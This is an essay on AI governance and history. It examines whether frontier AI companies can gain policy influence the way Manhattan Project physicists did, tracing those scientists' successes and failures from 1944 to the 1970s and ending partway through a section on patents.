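# Manhattan Project scientists and private AI developers: how their differences affect influence over policy

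## What is the Manhattan Project precedent for AI developers?

The Manhattan Project was the secret American programme that built the first atomic bombs during the Second World War. It began in 1942 as an Army project, and General Leslie Groves of the Army Corps of Engineers ran it until a civilian agency, the Atomic Energy Commission, took over at the start of 1947. Most of the money went into factories. Plants at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, separated uranium-235, the isotope that can explode, from the much more common uranium-238, while reactors at Hanford, Washington, made plutonium. A laboratory at Los Alamos, New Mexico, under the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer, designed the weapons. The project cost about $2 billion. In their 2019 essay *Five Ways AI Is Not Like the Manhattan Project*, Martin and Halina put that at about $30 billion in 2019 dollars and noted that the project started from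 nothing and produced two working types of bomb in three years. American aircraft dropped one of each type on Japan in August 1945.

The Manhattan Project physicists came out of the war famous, and for some years officials sought their views on nuclear policy. Some developers and observers of advanced AI today treat this as a precedent for the people who build a dangerous technology getting a say in what happens to it.

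Frontier AI developers, unlike Los Alamos, are companies. They train the most capable general-purpose AI models, and the usual examples are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The word "frontier" often implies danger as well as capability. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) uses "frontier AI" for highly capable models that could pose a severe risk to public safety. To give an idea of the companies' scale, Anthropic had raised $141 billion, still had $131 billion of it, and took in $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation. According to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document a company files before it sells shares to the public, this means it must balance its stockholders' profits against a stated public purpose and the interests of the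 people it affects.

### The seat-at-the-table argument

People rarely set out the reasoning behind the precedent in full. It seems to need four premises.

Premise 1: People who build a dangerous technology learn things about it that others do not know.

Premise 2: The state needs this expertise, either to use the technology or to govern it.

Premise 3: Because the state needs the builders, the builders gain influence over what it decides.

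Premise 4: Builders who care about safety can use that influence to make the technology safer.

Conclusion: Someone who fears the technology may have good reason to help build it.

There is also a background assumption, which is that somebody will build the technology anyway. Without it, the obvious way to prevent the harm would be to stay away. Anthropic makes the assumption openly in the constitution it wrote for its model Claude. In a passage that Lansing (2026), in *Anthropic Wants To Set The Rules*, quotes, the company calls its work a "calculated bet": if powerful AI is coming regardless, it is better to have safety-focused developers at the frontier than to leave the ground to others. (This is a wider claim than the seat-at-the-table argument. A careful company at the frontier might do some good simply by building its own models carefully, whether or not any official ever listened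 to it.)

The argument depends most on the step from need to influence, and people cite the physicists mainly to support that step. But a government that needs what an engineer knows can get it by paying a salary or asking the engineer's colleague, without changing its mind about anything. Influence doesn't automatically lead to safety either, since a company has other things to ask for. On its *Policy* page, Anthropic asks for mandatory safety disclosures and also for faster permits for the power plants and transmission lines that its data centres depend on.

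### Who draws the comparison

OpenAI came close to stating the argument in its 2018 Charter. It said it had to be at the cutting edge of AI capabilities to effectively address the effects of artificial general intelligence (AI that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work), because "policy and safety advocacy alone would be insufficient". This implies that outside advice would not be enough, however good it was. The company issued new principles in 2026, which put less emphasis on artificial general intelligence, according to index.vn's *OpenAI updates guiding principles with three key changes since the 2018 version*.

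Anthropic makes a milder version of this argument. It says it has a "front-row seat" to a technology that is improving faster than most people realise, and that governments should therefore hear its evidence. It lists laws in California, New York and Illinois that it has argued for. It also says industry alone should not govern the technology, so it claims, at least officially, the role of a witness and adviser.

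Outsiders also link building AI to influence over policy. In *Anthropic Against Itself*, an essay on the company's political position, Leicht assumes that Anthropic's "ability to stay in the room" depends on continued frontier performance. He also raises a difficulty that the four premises leave out. Officials value Anthropic's knowledge of its own models because few others have it, but opponents start to discount that knowledge once the company uses it to support a policy agenda. If a frontier developer reports an alarming finding and then asks for a law, sceptics have a reason to doubt the finding. If Leicht is right, developers' expertise gives them somewhat less influence each time they use it to argue for a policy.

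None of these company statements mentions the physicists. The link to 1945 shows up in what people in the field read. Richard Rhodes's 1986 history, *The Making of the Atomic Bomb*, has become essential reading for Anthropic's employees, according to a reporter for The Information who visited Rhodes. The company's book club ordered 100 copies and had Rhodes come to speak. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, counts the book among his favourites and has said that he identifies with Leo Szilard, the physicist who first conceived of the nuclear chain reaction and then campaigned to keep it under human control. Rhodes was less taken with the parallel. He was struck more by the moral panic over AI, which he thinks comes with every new technology, and he cited the preachers who called coal the devil's excrement. The book also has readers outside Anthropic. *Notes on nukes, IR, and AI from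 Arsenals of Folly*, written by someone who works on AI governance, mentions the attention the book has had "in AI circles lately" and describes its last chapters, where scientists and policymakers confront what the weapon means for world politics, as the most powerful.

Some commentators draw a political lesson for AI from the Manhattan Project, but they disagree about how long the scientists' influence lasted. Common Dreams' *Those Who Build the Doomsday Machines* (2026) concludes that scientists "possess considerable influence and agency", along with the responsibility that follows. Interconnects' *AI researchers' challenges*, an essay by an AI researcher, is more guarded. It argues that scientists held substantial political sway during the project, but that Oppenheimer's later hearings marked the end of their direct place in government decisions about security.

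### Calls for a "Manhattan Project for AI"

Most public uses of the comparison call for the government to spend heavily and move fast, and don't concern the builders' influence. In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended "a Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire advanced AI, and in February 2025 the Energy Secretary, Chris Wright, called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2". *The Manhattan Project Mindset* (Gibbons, 2026) collects both examples. The White House has since tied its own AI programme, the Genesis Mission, to the same history. The historian Adam Tooze objects to the comparison in a 2026 Caixin column, *不，人工智能竞赛不是当代的“曼哈顿计划”* ("No, the AI race is not a modern 'Manhattan Project'"). He argues that because Los Alamos sounds grave and reassuring, the comparison sanitizes the fact that a technology of great geopolitical importance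 came out of the private sector, from the commercial logic behind search engines and advertising.

These calls are about how a state should organise money and people, whereas the seat-at-the-table argument is about what the people who do the work get in return. Someone could easily accept one and reject the other, and the two may conflict. If the US government copied what it did in 1942, it would own the laboratories and pay the researchers, and a frontier AI developer would have much less to bargain with.

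### What scholars have made of the nuclear analogy

A fair amount of academic writing compares AI with nuclear technology, and Hatz's review is the best overview of it. She searched two academic databases, a preprint server and the web for English-language articles and reports, then checked their reference lists for more. She included works that were mainly about AI risks or governance and drew explicitly on the nuclear domain. She excluded those that discussed the analogy without engaging with an actual nuclear case or theory, made no recommendations, or only argued for extending existing law to AI weapons. The final review covered 43 works.

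Hatz sorts the 43 into four problem areas, covering the early development and governance of transformative technologies, international security and strategy, international institutions and agreements, and domestic safety regulation. She argues that comparisons can be useful even though, as critics often point out, the two technologies differ. Nuclear history supplies concepts such as deterrence, which writers have reworked for rival AI powers. It also supplies warnings, such as the failure of the Baruch Plan, the 1946 American proposal to put atomic energy under international control. The Soviet Union rejected the plan as an attempt to lock in American dominance. Because statesmen once took such plans seriously, the history also makes it more respectable to propose something equally ambitious now.

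This defence works for Hatz's purposes, but not for the seat-at-the-table argument, which uses the influence physicists gained by building the bomb as evidence that AI developers will gain influence by building AI. A prediction from a single past case requires the two cases to be alike, at least in whatever produced the influence. Hatz herself repeats a warning from two of her 43 works that the nuclear record is a sample of one and cannot be rerun.

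Martin and Halina, who are among the sceptics, give five differences between the Manhattan Project and AI development. The basic science was complete before the Manhattan Project began, whereas nobody understands the principles behind intelligence. The project had a narrow technical goal, and everyone knew after the first test that the project had reached it. Emigration from Europe and then the war put an unusual share of the world's experts to work on one aim, while AI experts are spread over competing businesses. The investment was unprecedented. The fear of a German bomb also gave the work an urgency that AI lacked.

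Martin and Halina's 2019 spending comparison is now out of date. They wrote that no AI project came near Manhattan Project spending and that such sums required a wealthy state, probably at war. Hoffman, Gold and Goswami (2026), in *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses*, report that Anthropic's filing disclosed $417 billion in future leases for computing and infrastructure, many times the cost of the bomb even after inflation.

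More importantly, the essay is about whether a crash programme for AI would succeed, not whether its builders would influence policy. Some of the five differences are relevant to both questions. Once a project with a clear end point is finished, its sponsor can do without some of the people who worked on it, but AI development has no end point in sight. A physicist who believed that Hitler might get the bomb first also had a strong reason to stay, whatever he thought of the Army's plans.

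The one similarity Martin and Halina allow is that technical specialists may be good at creating a technology, but their views on how to use it often "hold little sway" with the people who decide. Their example is the Franck Report of June 1945, in which a group of scientists at the University of Chicago urged the government not to use the bomb in a military attack. The government used it anyway. Martin and Halina therefore treat the Manhattan Project as a warning, though some AI developers find it encouraging.

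Gibbons, writing in September 2026, thinks earlier authors have neglected three parts of the comparison: command and control, safety, and the Manhattan Project framing itself. Her discussion of command is the most relevant to AI developers. In the United States, only the president can order the launch of nuclear weapons. Single individuals also decide whether to release a powerful AI model, which other people may then misuse on a large scale, but for Gibbons these individuals are the heads of companies, such as Amodei or OpenAI's Sam Altman. Oppenheimer never had that kind of power. If Gibbons's comparison is fair, AI chief executives start with control over whether their technology is released, a kind of control the physicists had to ask for.

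Almost nobody in this literature examines the builders' own influence, which is not one of Hatz's four areas. The nearest work in her review is a 2015 study by Katja Grace, who concluded that Szilard had at best limited or ambiguous success in keeping fission research secret and alerting policymakers to the danger. That finding complicates using Szilard as a model. The gap may partly reflect Hatz's selection rules, which would exclude histories of the physicists written without AI in mind. *Strange Stability* (Matias 2026), a review of a history of Cold War science advisers, is a rare attempt to connect such history to current technology. Matias draws lessons for technology policy from, among other things, later activists' admiration for the physicists Hans Bethe and Richard Garwin, who held contracts with weapons makers.

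### Access, leverage and outside options

"Influence" is too loose a word for the comparison, because it covers both being listened to and being obeyed. Access means being consulted or heard by decision-makers, which need not change what they decide. Oppenheimer had access in October 1945, when he met President Truman in the Oval Office and said he felt he had blood on his hands. Few citizens get that close to a president, but the meeting gained Oppenheimer nothing. *AI's Oppenheimer Moment* (Torenberg, 2026) recounts that it was hostile and that Truman later called him a crybaby in a letter.

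Builders have leverage when they can change a decision because the decider needs something they can give or withhold. Torenberg, who writes for the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, illustrates this with an invented example in which a private corporation headed by Oppenheimer owns the only two atomic bombs in 1945. Oppenheimer calls Truman with news of a successful test, and Truman says he will buy both. Oppenheimer replies that the board is not comfortable with their use on cities, and offers a demonstration at sea or a bomb with a switch that disarms it over populated areas. Truman now has to negotiate. Torenberg told the story to criticize Anthropic, which was then in dispute with the Pentagon over military uses of its models, and he thinks a government should not accept such terms. The example is useful even to those who disagree with him, because the real Oppenheimer could not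 have set terms for Truman.

The imaginary company might not keep its leverage over Truman. If it handed over both bombs along with the drawings, and the Army built the third bomb itself, the company's leverage would last about a week. If it refused, and soldiers came the next morning to take the bombs, its leverage would end with the first open quarrel. Leverage is durable if it survives both the delivery of the first product and an open disagreement with the state. The company would have durable leverage if its bombs stopped working without its monthly service and the Army could neither seize nor copy its workshop.

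How much anyone can demand depends on outside options, meaning what each party can fall back on if it refuses a deal. In Torenberg's story, Truman's alternative is to invade Japan, with casualty projections in the millions, so he might accept a lot of interference from the board. He would accept none if a second company were selling the same bomb without conditions. A buyer will concede at most the difference between the offer and his next best alternative. Likewise, a company can afford to lose the government as a buyer if it has many other customers, but not if it has none.

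This implies that a difference between the two cases matters only if it changes what the state needs from the builders or what the builders lose by refusing. Klyman and Piliero's *AI and the A-bomb* (2024) lists ten ways in which AI differs from nuclear weapons. Private-sector leadership of AI development passes this test because it affects what the state already owns and what it has to ask for. So does the fact that developers often make AI systems openly available, because the state can download those systems without bargaining for them. AI's potential resemblance to human intelligence fails the test because it doesn't by itself improve either side's bargaining position.

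Refusing can bring losses other than a cancelled contract. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic IPO filing warns of 'political backlash' over AI safety*, reports that Anthropic warned investors its stance on AI safety could bring "heightened scrutiny, political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action". A company with plenty of other customers can still be badly hurt by a disagreement with a government that also regulates it.

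The test can also have different results for a firm, its founders and its employees. At Anthropic, a company of the seven co-founders will hold a single share that carries 50.1% of the vote on most matters put to stockholders, while a trust of outsiders with no financial stake elects most of the board. Employees get a special class of share that votes only on certain limited questions, according to Anthropic. A contract that the Pentagon badly wants may therefore put the founders in a strong position while leaving the engineers who do the work in about the same position as the physicists at Los Alamos, who could object but could easily be overruled.

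## How much influence did the physicists have, and why did it shrink?

In 1941, when the United States committed to serious work on an atomic bomb, President Roosevelt reserved decisions about its use for himself and a small Top Policy Group. Its members were the vice president, the secretary of war, the Army's chief of staff and two science administrators. The administrators were Vannevar Bush, an engineer who ran the government's wartime research agency, and his deputy James Conant, a chemist and the president of Harvard. None of the physicists who would design the bomb belonged to the group. According to Palladium's *Leo Szilard’s Failed Quest to Build a Ruling Class* (2021), Bush and Conant mostly ignored advice that reached them outside official channels. When the physicist Ernest Lawrence pressed for faster work, Bush told him to put his complaints through the internal mechanism or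 be "utterly on the outside".

The physicists started without a vote, so they could get what they wanted only by persuading people who had one. They won one large fight over American law, in 1945 and 1946, but lost most of the others in the first ten years.

### Whether to use the bomb (1944–1945)

Niels Bohr, the Danish physicist whose work underlay the modern picture of the atom, was the first to try. In 1944 he met Roosevelt and Winston Churchill and urged them to tell the Soviet Union about the project, hoping to prevent an arms race after the war. Ord (2022), in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*, thinks Bohr had persuaded Roosevelt before Churchill blocked the idea. Churchill thought Bohr "ought to be confined" (quoted in Mian, Prager and von Hippel 2021). That September the two leaders secretly agreed to tell the Soviets nothing and to have Bohr watched.

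Leo Szilard also had little influence. In May 1945 he tried to see the new president, Harry Truman, who sent him to James Byrnes, soon to be secretary of state. Szilard argued against bombing Japan and proposed that a group of scientists advise the Cabinet directly. Byrnes later wrote that Szilard's "desire to participate in policymaking made an unfavorable impression on me".

*The Franck Report* (Franck, Hughes and colleagues, 1945), written in June by a committee at the project's Chicago laboratory, asked the government to demonstrate the bomb to representatives of the United Nations, in a desert or on a barren island, before it considered using the weapon on Japan. The committee argued that a surprise attack would destroy the trust needed for an agreement on international control. If no agreement was possible, it argued, the arms race would begin the morning after the first explosion,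 so the United States would do better to delay that explosion while it built up its stockpile. The committee guessed that other countries might need three or four years to overcome the American head start, and the Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949.

The forecast was good, but it changed nothing, partly because it came too late. On 1 June, the Interim Committee, which Secretary of War Henry Stimson had set up to advise on atomic policy, decided in favour of using the bomb on Japan as soon as possible and without warning, according to the Nuclear Museum's *The Franck Report* (2017). Franck's group did not finish until 11 June. The group had also been too modest, writing that they did "not presume to speak authoritatively on problems of national and international policy". Even so, project officials were angry enough to ink out some of the group's sentences in every copy.

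The Interim Committee had its own scientific panel, made up of Oppenheimer, Lawrence, Enrico Fermi, who had built the first reactor, and Arthur Compton, who was in charge of the Chicago work. Compton, Lawrence and colleagues (1945), in *Science Panel’s Report to the Interim Committee*, wrote on 16 June that they could propose no demonstration likely to end the war and saw "no acceptable alternative to direct military use". The government then did what the panel advised, but this is weak evidence of influence because the committee had reached the same conclusion two weeks earlier. The panel also recommended telling Russia, France and China about the bomb before using it, and inviting their ideas on cooperation. This recommendation is a better test of influence because the government hadn't already adopted it. In July, Truman told Stalin only that the United States had a new weapon of unusual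 force.

The panel also claimed no special competence in political or military problems, and said that its members, as scientists, had "no proprietary rights" in the matter. A company would be unlikely to say that about its own product.

Szilard tried once more on 17 July, when he and nearly 70 Chicago colleagues petitioned Truman not to use the bomb unless Japan had seen the surrender terms and refused them. The petition never reached Truman. Ord thinks its main effect was to encourage General Groves to act against Szilard and fire many of the signatories. According to the Nuclear Museum, Groves also wrote to Churchill's scientific adviser looking for evidence that Szilard had leaked secrets to the British, but he found nothing he could use.

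The protesters had little work left to withhold. The Chicago laboratory's main job had been to design the reactors that made plutonium, and those were running by the summer of 1945. The government still needed Los Alamos, at least until the test in July, but that laboratory's director had signed the panel's report. A mass resignation there might have delayed the bomb, but nobody organised one. Gronlund (2023), in *Physicists Built the Bomb, Urged Restraint Too*, names Joseph Rotblat as the only scientist who left the project on moral grounds. Galison and Bernstein (1989), in *In Any Light*, found that doubts spread among the scientists only shortly before Hiroshima, and that few opposed using the bomb on Japan even then. The events of 1945 are therefore weak evidence about what builders can achieve with leverage, because these builders had little and hardly tried to use it.

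### Who should control atomic energy (1945–1946)

After the war, some of the same people had much more influence over policy. The War Department had drafted the May-Johnson bill, named after its sponsors, to govern atomic energy in peacetime, and on 3 October 1945 Truman urged Congress to pass it quickly. The bill would have created a commission with sole custody of raw materials, plants and patents, and allowed military officers to fill the two most powerful posts. A researcher who shared atomic information could have faced prison or a fine of up to $100,000. These details come from the National WWII Museum's *The Atomic Energy Act of 1946*. Representative Andrew May allowed a single day of hearings, at which Groves and Bush spoke for the bill.

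Complaints about the bill came from Chicago and from the uranium plant at Oak Ridge, and the best-known physicists did not lead the opposition. Oppenheimer, Fermi and Lawrence all considered the bill acceptable, though Oppenheimer had some misgivings, according to the Energy Department's history *The Manhattan Project*. Szilard and others went to Washington, met a group of congressmen and gave interviews. In November they founded the Federation of Atomic Scientists, which had a small office and one secretary. Their allies had far more members and included the League of Women Voters, the Farm Bureau and the Congress of Industrial Organizations, a federation of trade unions. That autumn, Time's *The Guilty Men* described a House committee "flooded with scientists' protests" that had begun to overhaul the bill. It also reported that some scientists talked of breaking the Army's secrecy rules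 to force a showdown.

May gave in and added a second day of hearings, where Szilard and the physicist Herbert Anderson warned that such a strict law would keep young scientists out of the field. This warning was about the closest the campaign came to real leverage, because the government owned the laboratories but could not order physicists to work in them in peacetime, and many were already returning to their universities. It is impossible to know how much the warning influenced Congress.

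Truman withdrew his support from the bill. Senator Brien McMahon of Connecticut took the subject to a special Senate committee, advised by the physicist Edward Condon, and introduced a replacement bill on 20 December. Groves fought it, objecting among other things to civilian custody of the weapons. The Senate passed it on 1 June 1946, and Truman signed it into law as the Atomic Energy Act on 1 August. The act put five civilian commissioners in charge of the new Atomic Energy Commission.

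The scientists did not get all they wanted. The Senate added a Military Liaison Committee, and the president could order the commission to hand weapons to the armed forces whenever he thought it necessary. The Act made weapons information secret, so the National WWII Museum seems too generous when it also credits the scientists with relaxing the restrictions on sharing research.

In *Our History*, the Federation of American Scientists, the Federation's successor, calls itself "instrumental" in passing the Act. A more neutral account, The President and the Bomb's *US Atomic Energy Act of 1946*, also says that the scientists' movement in particular pushed the argument that May-Johnson, the first bill, gave the military too much power, and that this argument sank it. But others had their own reasons to dislike the bill. The Bureau of the Budget had not cleared it, several senators wanted the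 subject for themselves, and a civilian president had little to lose from civilian control. Uncompromising lobbying by a few hundred physicists would probably have failed against a united government. They most likely stopped a bill that might otherwise have gone through in October before many people had read it, which gave everyone else time to object.

### International control (1946)

Many of the scientists cared more about a treaty than about the domestic law. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) begins its list of proposals with Bohr's from July 1944, followed by a memorandum Bush and Conant wrote that September.

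Oppenheimer came closest to turning the idea into policy. Early in 1946 the State Department gave the problem to a committee under Dean Acheson, the under secretary of state, and a board of consultants under David Lilienthal, who ran a large public power authority. Oppenheimer, the only nuclear physicist on the board, taught the other members the subject and supplied much of the plan. The Acheson-Lilienthal report, published in March, proposed an international authority that would own the world's uranium mines and operate every plant capable of making bomb material, leaving countries only the safer work. Inspectors would not have to guess what a national uranium plant was for, because no country would be allowed to have one.

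Oppenheimer's expertise did give him influence here, because the officials had not made up their minds and needed someone to tell them which activities were dangerous. Truman then chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the plan at the United Nations. Baruch added penalties for violators that no member of the Security Council could veto, and the Soviet Union rejected the plan. The Nuclear Museum lists the discovery of Soviet spying among the reasons the negotiations broke down.

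Smithsonian Magazine's *Atomic Energy Campaign* (2023) puts some of the blame on the scientists, whose publicity campaign never raised enough money to expand from radio into print and never told listeners what to do. On this view, public opinion might have pushed Truman to keep negotiating. Perhaps it would have, but Stalin also had to agree, and the scientists would have had no influence over him however much they had in Washington. His spies had already given him much of what the Americans were offering to share, and his own bomb programme was under way.

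### The hydrogen bomb (1949–1950)

The new Act gave scientists a formal place in government, a General Advisory Committee to the Atomic Energy Commission. Oppenheimer chaired it, and Conant, Fermi and the physicist Isidor Rabi were members. Richard Hewlett, later the commission's chief historian, thought that in the early years the committee had more influence than the commission. Having influence over the programme did not always satisfy the scientists who had fought for civilian control. Hewlett and Duncan's *Atomic Shield* describes an angry letter of 1948 from Louis Ridenour, who had campaigned for the McMahon bill and thought that the commissioners were afraid of conservatives in Congress and the armed forces.

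After the Soviet test of August 1949, the commission asked the committee whether to begin an all-out effort to build a hydrogen bomb, then called the Super. All eight members who met that October opposed it. The General Advisory Committee (1949) estimated that the weapon would have hundreds of times the explosive effect of existing bombs, with no upper limit except the difficulty of delivering it. Six members wanted an unqualified commitment not to develop it. In a separate statement, Fermi and Rabi proposed that the United States invite other countries to join a pledge to renounce it. They argued that existing physical methods would probably detect a foreign test, and that the United States already had enough atomic bombs to retaliate.

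In the same report, they asked for more bomb material and more work on atomic weapons for the battlefield, so they did not oppose nuclear weapons in general. They also estimated that a concentrated effort had a better than even chance of producing the Super within five years, which made it harder to present their advice as a technical judgment. The first test of a full-scale device came three years after the report.

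The committee could only recommend. The commission split three to two against the crash programme and told Truman, in a memorandum printed in the State Department's *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1949*, that the question could not "be finally resolved within the Commission". The Joint Chiefs of Staff wanted the weapon, and so did McMahon, the scientists' most useful ally of 1946. His fight for civilian control of the bombs had never committed him to having fewer of them. On 31 January 1950 Truman announced that the work would go ahead.

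The state needed physicists badly at this point, because nobody yet knew how to make the thing work. It did not need these particular physicists to approve. Lawrence campaigned for the weapon, and Edward Teller, who had been working on the idea since 1942, went looking for recruits. Some scientists refused to join, but too few to stop the programme. Galison and Bernstein also show that the opponents had been inconsistent. Oppenheimer and Conant had supported work on the Super, despite some doubts, until early September 1949. An official who wanted to discount their advice could fairly ask what had changed in two months. (The main thing that had changed was the Soviet bomb, which other people took as the best reason to go ahead.)

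A quarter-century later, Scientific American's *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb* judged the overruled advice "basically correct". That may well be right, but the judgment came too late to help the committee in 1950.

### The Oppenheimer hearing (1954)

By the end of 1953 Oppenheimer had left the advisory committee and was only a consultant to the commission. The government suspended his security clearance that December, and a three-man board heard his case the following spring. The charges concerned his Communist associations before and during the war, his honesty with security officers, and his opposition to the hydrogen bomb. In extracts from the hearing in Time's *The Oppenheimer Case*, Oppenheimer tried to present the 1949 advice on the bomb as less than permanent opposition. The commission's lawyer, Roger Robb, read him the sentence he had signed, that "a super bomb should never be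 produced", and Oppenheimer conceded that he had opposed the programme itself.

At the end of June the commissioners voted four to one against Oppenheimer, about a day before his contract and clearance would have run out anyway. Rabi had told the board that if the commission did not want Oppenheimer's advice, it could simply stop consulting him. That was true for the commission, but withdrawing his clearance also stopped every other part of the government from consulting him on secret matters. It also showed other advisers that they might lose their own clearances if they made unpopular recommendations. Energy Secretary Jennifer Granholm vacated the decision in 2022, 55 years after Oppenheimer's death.

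Other scientists had been under pressure for years by then. *Atomic secrets and the red scare*, a Physics World review of historian Jessica Wang's *American Science in an Age of Anxiety*, lists loyalty oaths, FBI investigations and visa refusals. Condon, who had advised McMahon's committee, was among those investigated. Scientists who backed the weapons programme kept their access. Teller, for example, testified against Oppenheimer, successfully lobbied for a second weapons laboratory and was still advising presidents in the 1980s.

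### A partial recovery (1957–1973)

Scientists still had a direct place in security decisions after Oppenheimer's hearings, although an essay in the previous section dated its end to them. In October 1957 the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, and within weeks President Eisenhower had brought a group of scientists into the White House as the President's Science Advisory Committee. James Killian, the president of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, led it, and Rabi was a member. Eisenhower suspected that the demands he faced for new missiles were inflated. He wanted technical advice from people who did not work for the armed services, and for a few years he could not easily get it from anyone but these scientists.

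The physicists used their influence on nuclear testing. In 1958 Hans Bethe, who had headed the theoretical division at Los Alamos, led a panel on whether the United States could detect secret Soviet tests, and experts from both sides met in Geneva that summer. Scientists outside government tried to persuade the public. According to Gronlund, Rotblat calculated that the Americans had greatly understated the radioactivity from their tests, and the chemist Linus Pauling gathered 11,000 signatures around the world for an appeal. She also credits the Pugwash conferences, private meetings of scientists from both blocs, with laying some of the groundwork for a treaty. In 1963 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union agreed to ban all tests except those underground.

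The 1963 test ban treaty was a success, though it is hard to say how much credit the scientists deserve. The Cuban missile crisis of 1962 had frightened both governments, and many parents were worried about radioactive fallout in milk. The treaty also left the weapons laboratories free to test underground, which they did for almost thirty years.

President Richard Nixon abolished the committee in 1973, after some of its members had publicly disagreed with him. Some opposed his missile defence system, and Richard Garwin, a physicist who had helped to design the first hydrogen bomb, testified to Congress against the supersonic airliner that the White House wanted to build. The committee's influence had depended on presidents finding it useful, and Nixon no longer did.

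Scientists continued to have some influence from outside. Gronlund's most convincing example concerns a 1974 treaty that limited the size of underground nuclear tests. Ratification had stalled because Moscow trusted measurements from distant seismometers, while Washington insisted on a cable beside the test shaft. A few American and Soviet physicists proposed that each country let the other's scientists measure one of its tests by both methods. The governments did this in 1988, the seismic method proved good enough, and ratification followed. Gronlund also describes a pledge by 6,500 academic scientists and engineers to refuse money from Ronald Reagan's missile defence programme, a rare case of potential builders jointly withholding their work. She helped write a status report on the boycott at the time, so she is a participant as well as a witness. The boycott's effect is hard to isolate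 because the programme survived until 1993, by which time the Soviet Union had collapsed.

### Did the scientists fail?

Samo Burja and Zachary Lerangis, who wrote a report on the wartime episodes, conclude that to affect decisions reliably you must be the person who makes them, and that prestige, expertise, good arguments and access to powerful people are not enough. According to a shorter version of the case in Palladium, Szilard had "no leverage" and little political skill, while Bush succeeded because he understood Washington, had an organisation behind him and generally left policy to the statesmen.

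Bohr's meetings, the Franck Report and the petition all fit this pattern well. The hydrogen bomb decision came later but fits even better, because Truman overruled an advisory committee that had the advantages Szilard lacked. Congress had created the committee, its members were eminent, and they unanimously opposed a crash programme.

Bush got the research agency and the bomb he wanted. But he and Conant also wanted to approach the Soviets during the war, and Galison and Bernstein report that their advice on this failed, as Bohr's had. Both men sat on the Top Policy Group. If they could not persuade Roosevelt, Szilard probably would not have succeeded even with better manners and a better grasp of procedure. This supports the claim that only the decision-maker decides, but it undermines the claim that Bush shows how an adviser should seek influence.

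Some readers of Burja and Lerangis accept only a weaker version of their argument, that anyone who wants influence needs a realistic idea of how the institutions around them work. Others reply that Szilard and Bohr were far from naive and failed because their task was extremely hard. They add that scientists tend to succeed when governments already want something close to what the scientists propose. I find no episode here that contradicts this reply.

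The events of 1946 are evidence against the strong version. Szilard and his colleagues had no vote in Congress but still changed what it did. Palladium concedes part of this, noting that they won civilian control but not control by scientists. That distinction matters less than it seems, because hardly anyone except Szilard wanted scientists to govern, and advisers who get the law they campaigned for have had influence in any ordinary sense.

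Historians of the scientists' movement put the 1946 campaign at the centre. The standard account, Smith's *A peril and a hope* (1965), covers 1945 to 1947. Wang (1999), as summarised by Physics World, argues that the Federation won because it organised public support and openly asserted the right of experts to be heard, and that scientists lost influence when, under anticommunist pressure, they began negotiating quietly for limited goals.

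The Act and the test ban both support Wang's argument, since in each case a public campaign backed the people inside government. The hydrogen bomb decision also supports it, because the advisory committee argued in secret and the League of Women Voters could not have helped, although the committee's members did ask the government to declassify enough for a public statement. But the scientists changed their methods at the same time as the politics changed. In the same few years, Americans learned that the Soviets had the bomb and that spies had probably helped them get it. The record doesn't show whether scientists who continued to campaign loudly would have kept their influence or lost their clearances sooner.

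The scientists helped determine which Americans would run the atomic programme, but they had much less influence over what it was for. Portside, drawing on Smith's book, lists what the Chicago scientists wanted: a preview of the bomb for Japan, with a chance to surrender before it was used; an end to official secrecy in science; no arms race; and international institutions to govern the technology. By 1950 they had achieved none of these in full.

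### What gave them influence, and what took it away

Knowing things few others knew helped the scientists most when officials were undecided and lacked a particular fact. Acheson's committee needed to know which plants were dangerous, and Eisenhower needed to know whether anyone could detect a secret test. The scientists' knowledge helped them far less in 1945 and 1949, when officials thought they knew enough to decide and regarded the remaining questions as political.

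Prestige gave the physicists access to policymakers, and in the autumn of 1945 it also drew the attention of newspapers and of voters who had never thought about physics. It lost some of its force once famous physicists were on both sides. Allies in Congress and in civic groups did the most to turn the physicists' protest into law, but they had their own aims. McMahon, for example, backed the hydrogen bomb.

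Continuing need is the cause that matters most to the seat-at-the-table argument, but it did not always give the physicists influence. The government needed and paid nuclear physicists throughout these years. It needed them more in 1950 than in the summer of 1946, yet listened to their objections less. Premise 3, that need produces influence, held only when the scientists the government needed were also the ones objecting, and when it could not get the same work from their colleagues. After 1949 neither condition held. The Cold War made dissent look disloyal, the profession was divided, and the state could end an adviser's access by withdrawing a clearance or, as Nixon did, by closing the committee the adviser sat on.

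## What changes when private firms rather than the state own the work?

Many Manhattan Project scientists worked for contractors rather than the government, though people often contrast the "government scientists" of 1945 with today's private developers. The University of California ran Los Alamos, and the University of Chicago ran the laboratory where Szilard and Franck worked, each under a contract with the Army. Companies ran the factories. Los Alamos became the model for the contractor-operated laboratory, which the government owns and pays for but a university or company runs and staffs.

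The scientists had to fight to keep Los Alamos civilian. Groves meant to run it as a military post with the senior physicists as officers, and Oppenheimer was willing to take a commission. Rabi and another physicist, Robert Bacher, warned him that good people would not come to work under military discipline. Early in 1943 Groves and Conant promised that the laboratory would stay civilian at least until its later, more dangerous stages, and it stayed civilian throughout. Bacher wrote in his acceptance letter that it would also serve as his resignation on the day the Army took over. The physicists had leverage because the Army needed people who could refuse to come, but they used it to improve their working conditions and did not ask for a say over the bomb.

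Once the Army took charge, university employment gave the scientists little protection. The Army set the task, owned what Los Alamos made and decided who could work on the project. In 1942 Groves drafted a letter asking for Szilard to be interned as an enemy alien, and stopped only because Stimson refused.

### Who owned the inventions

The government also took the patents. Everyone engaged in the work, "both scientific and industrial", had to assign all rights in their inventions to the government, according to Stimson's description of the rule (quoted in Picker, 2014). *Patenting the bomb* (Wellerstein, 2008) describes this as a secret attempt to monopolize patents on nuclear weapons and nuclear energy. Patents are normally public, so the project used an obscure law to file applications in secret.

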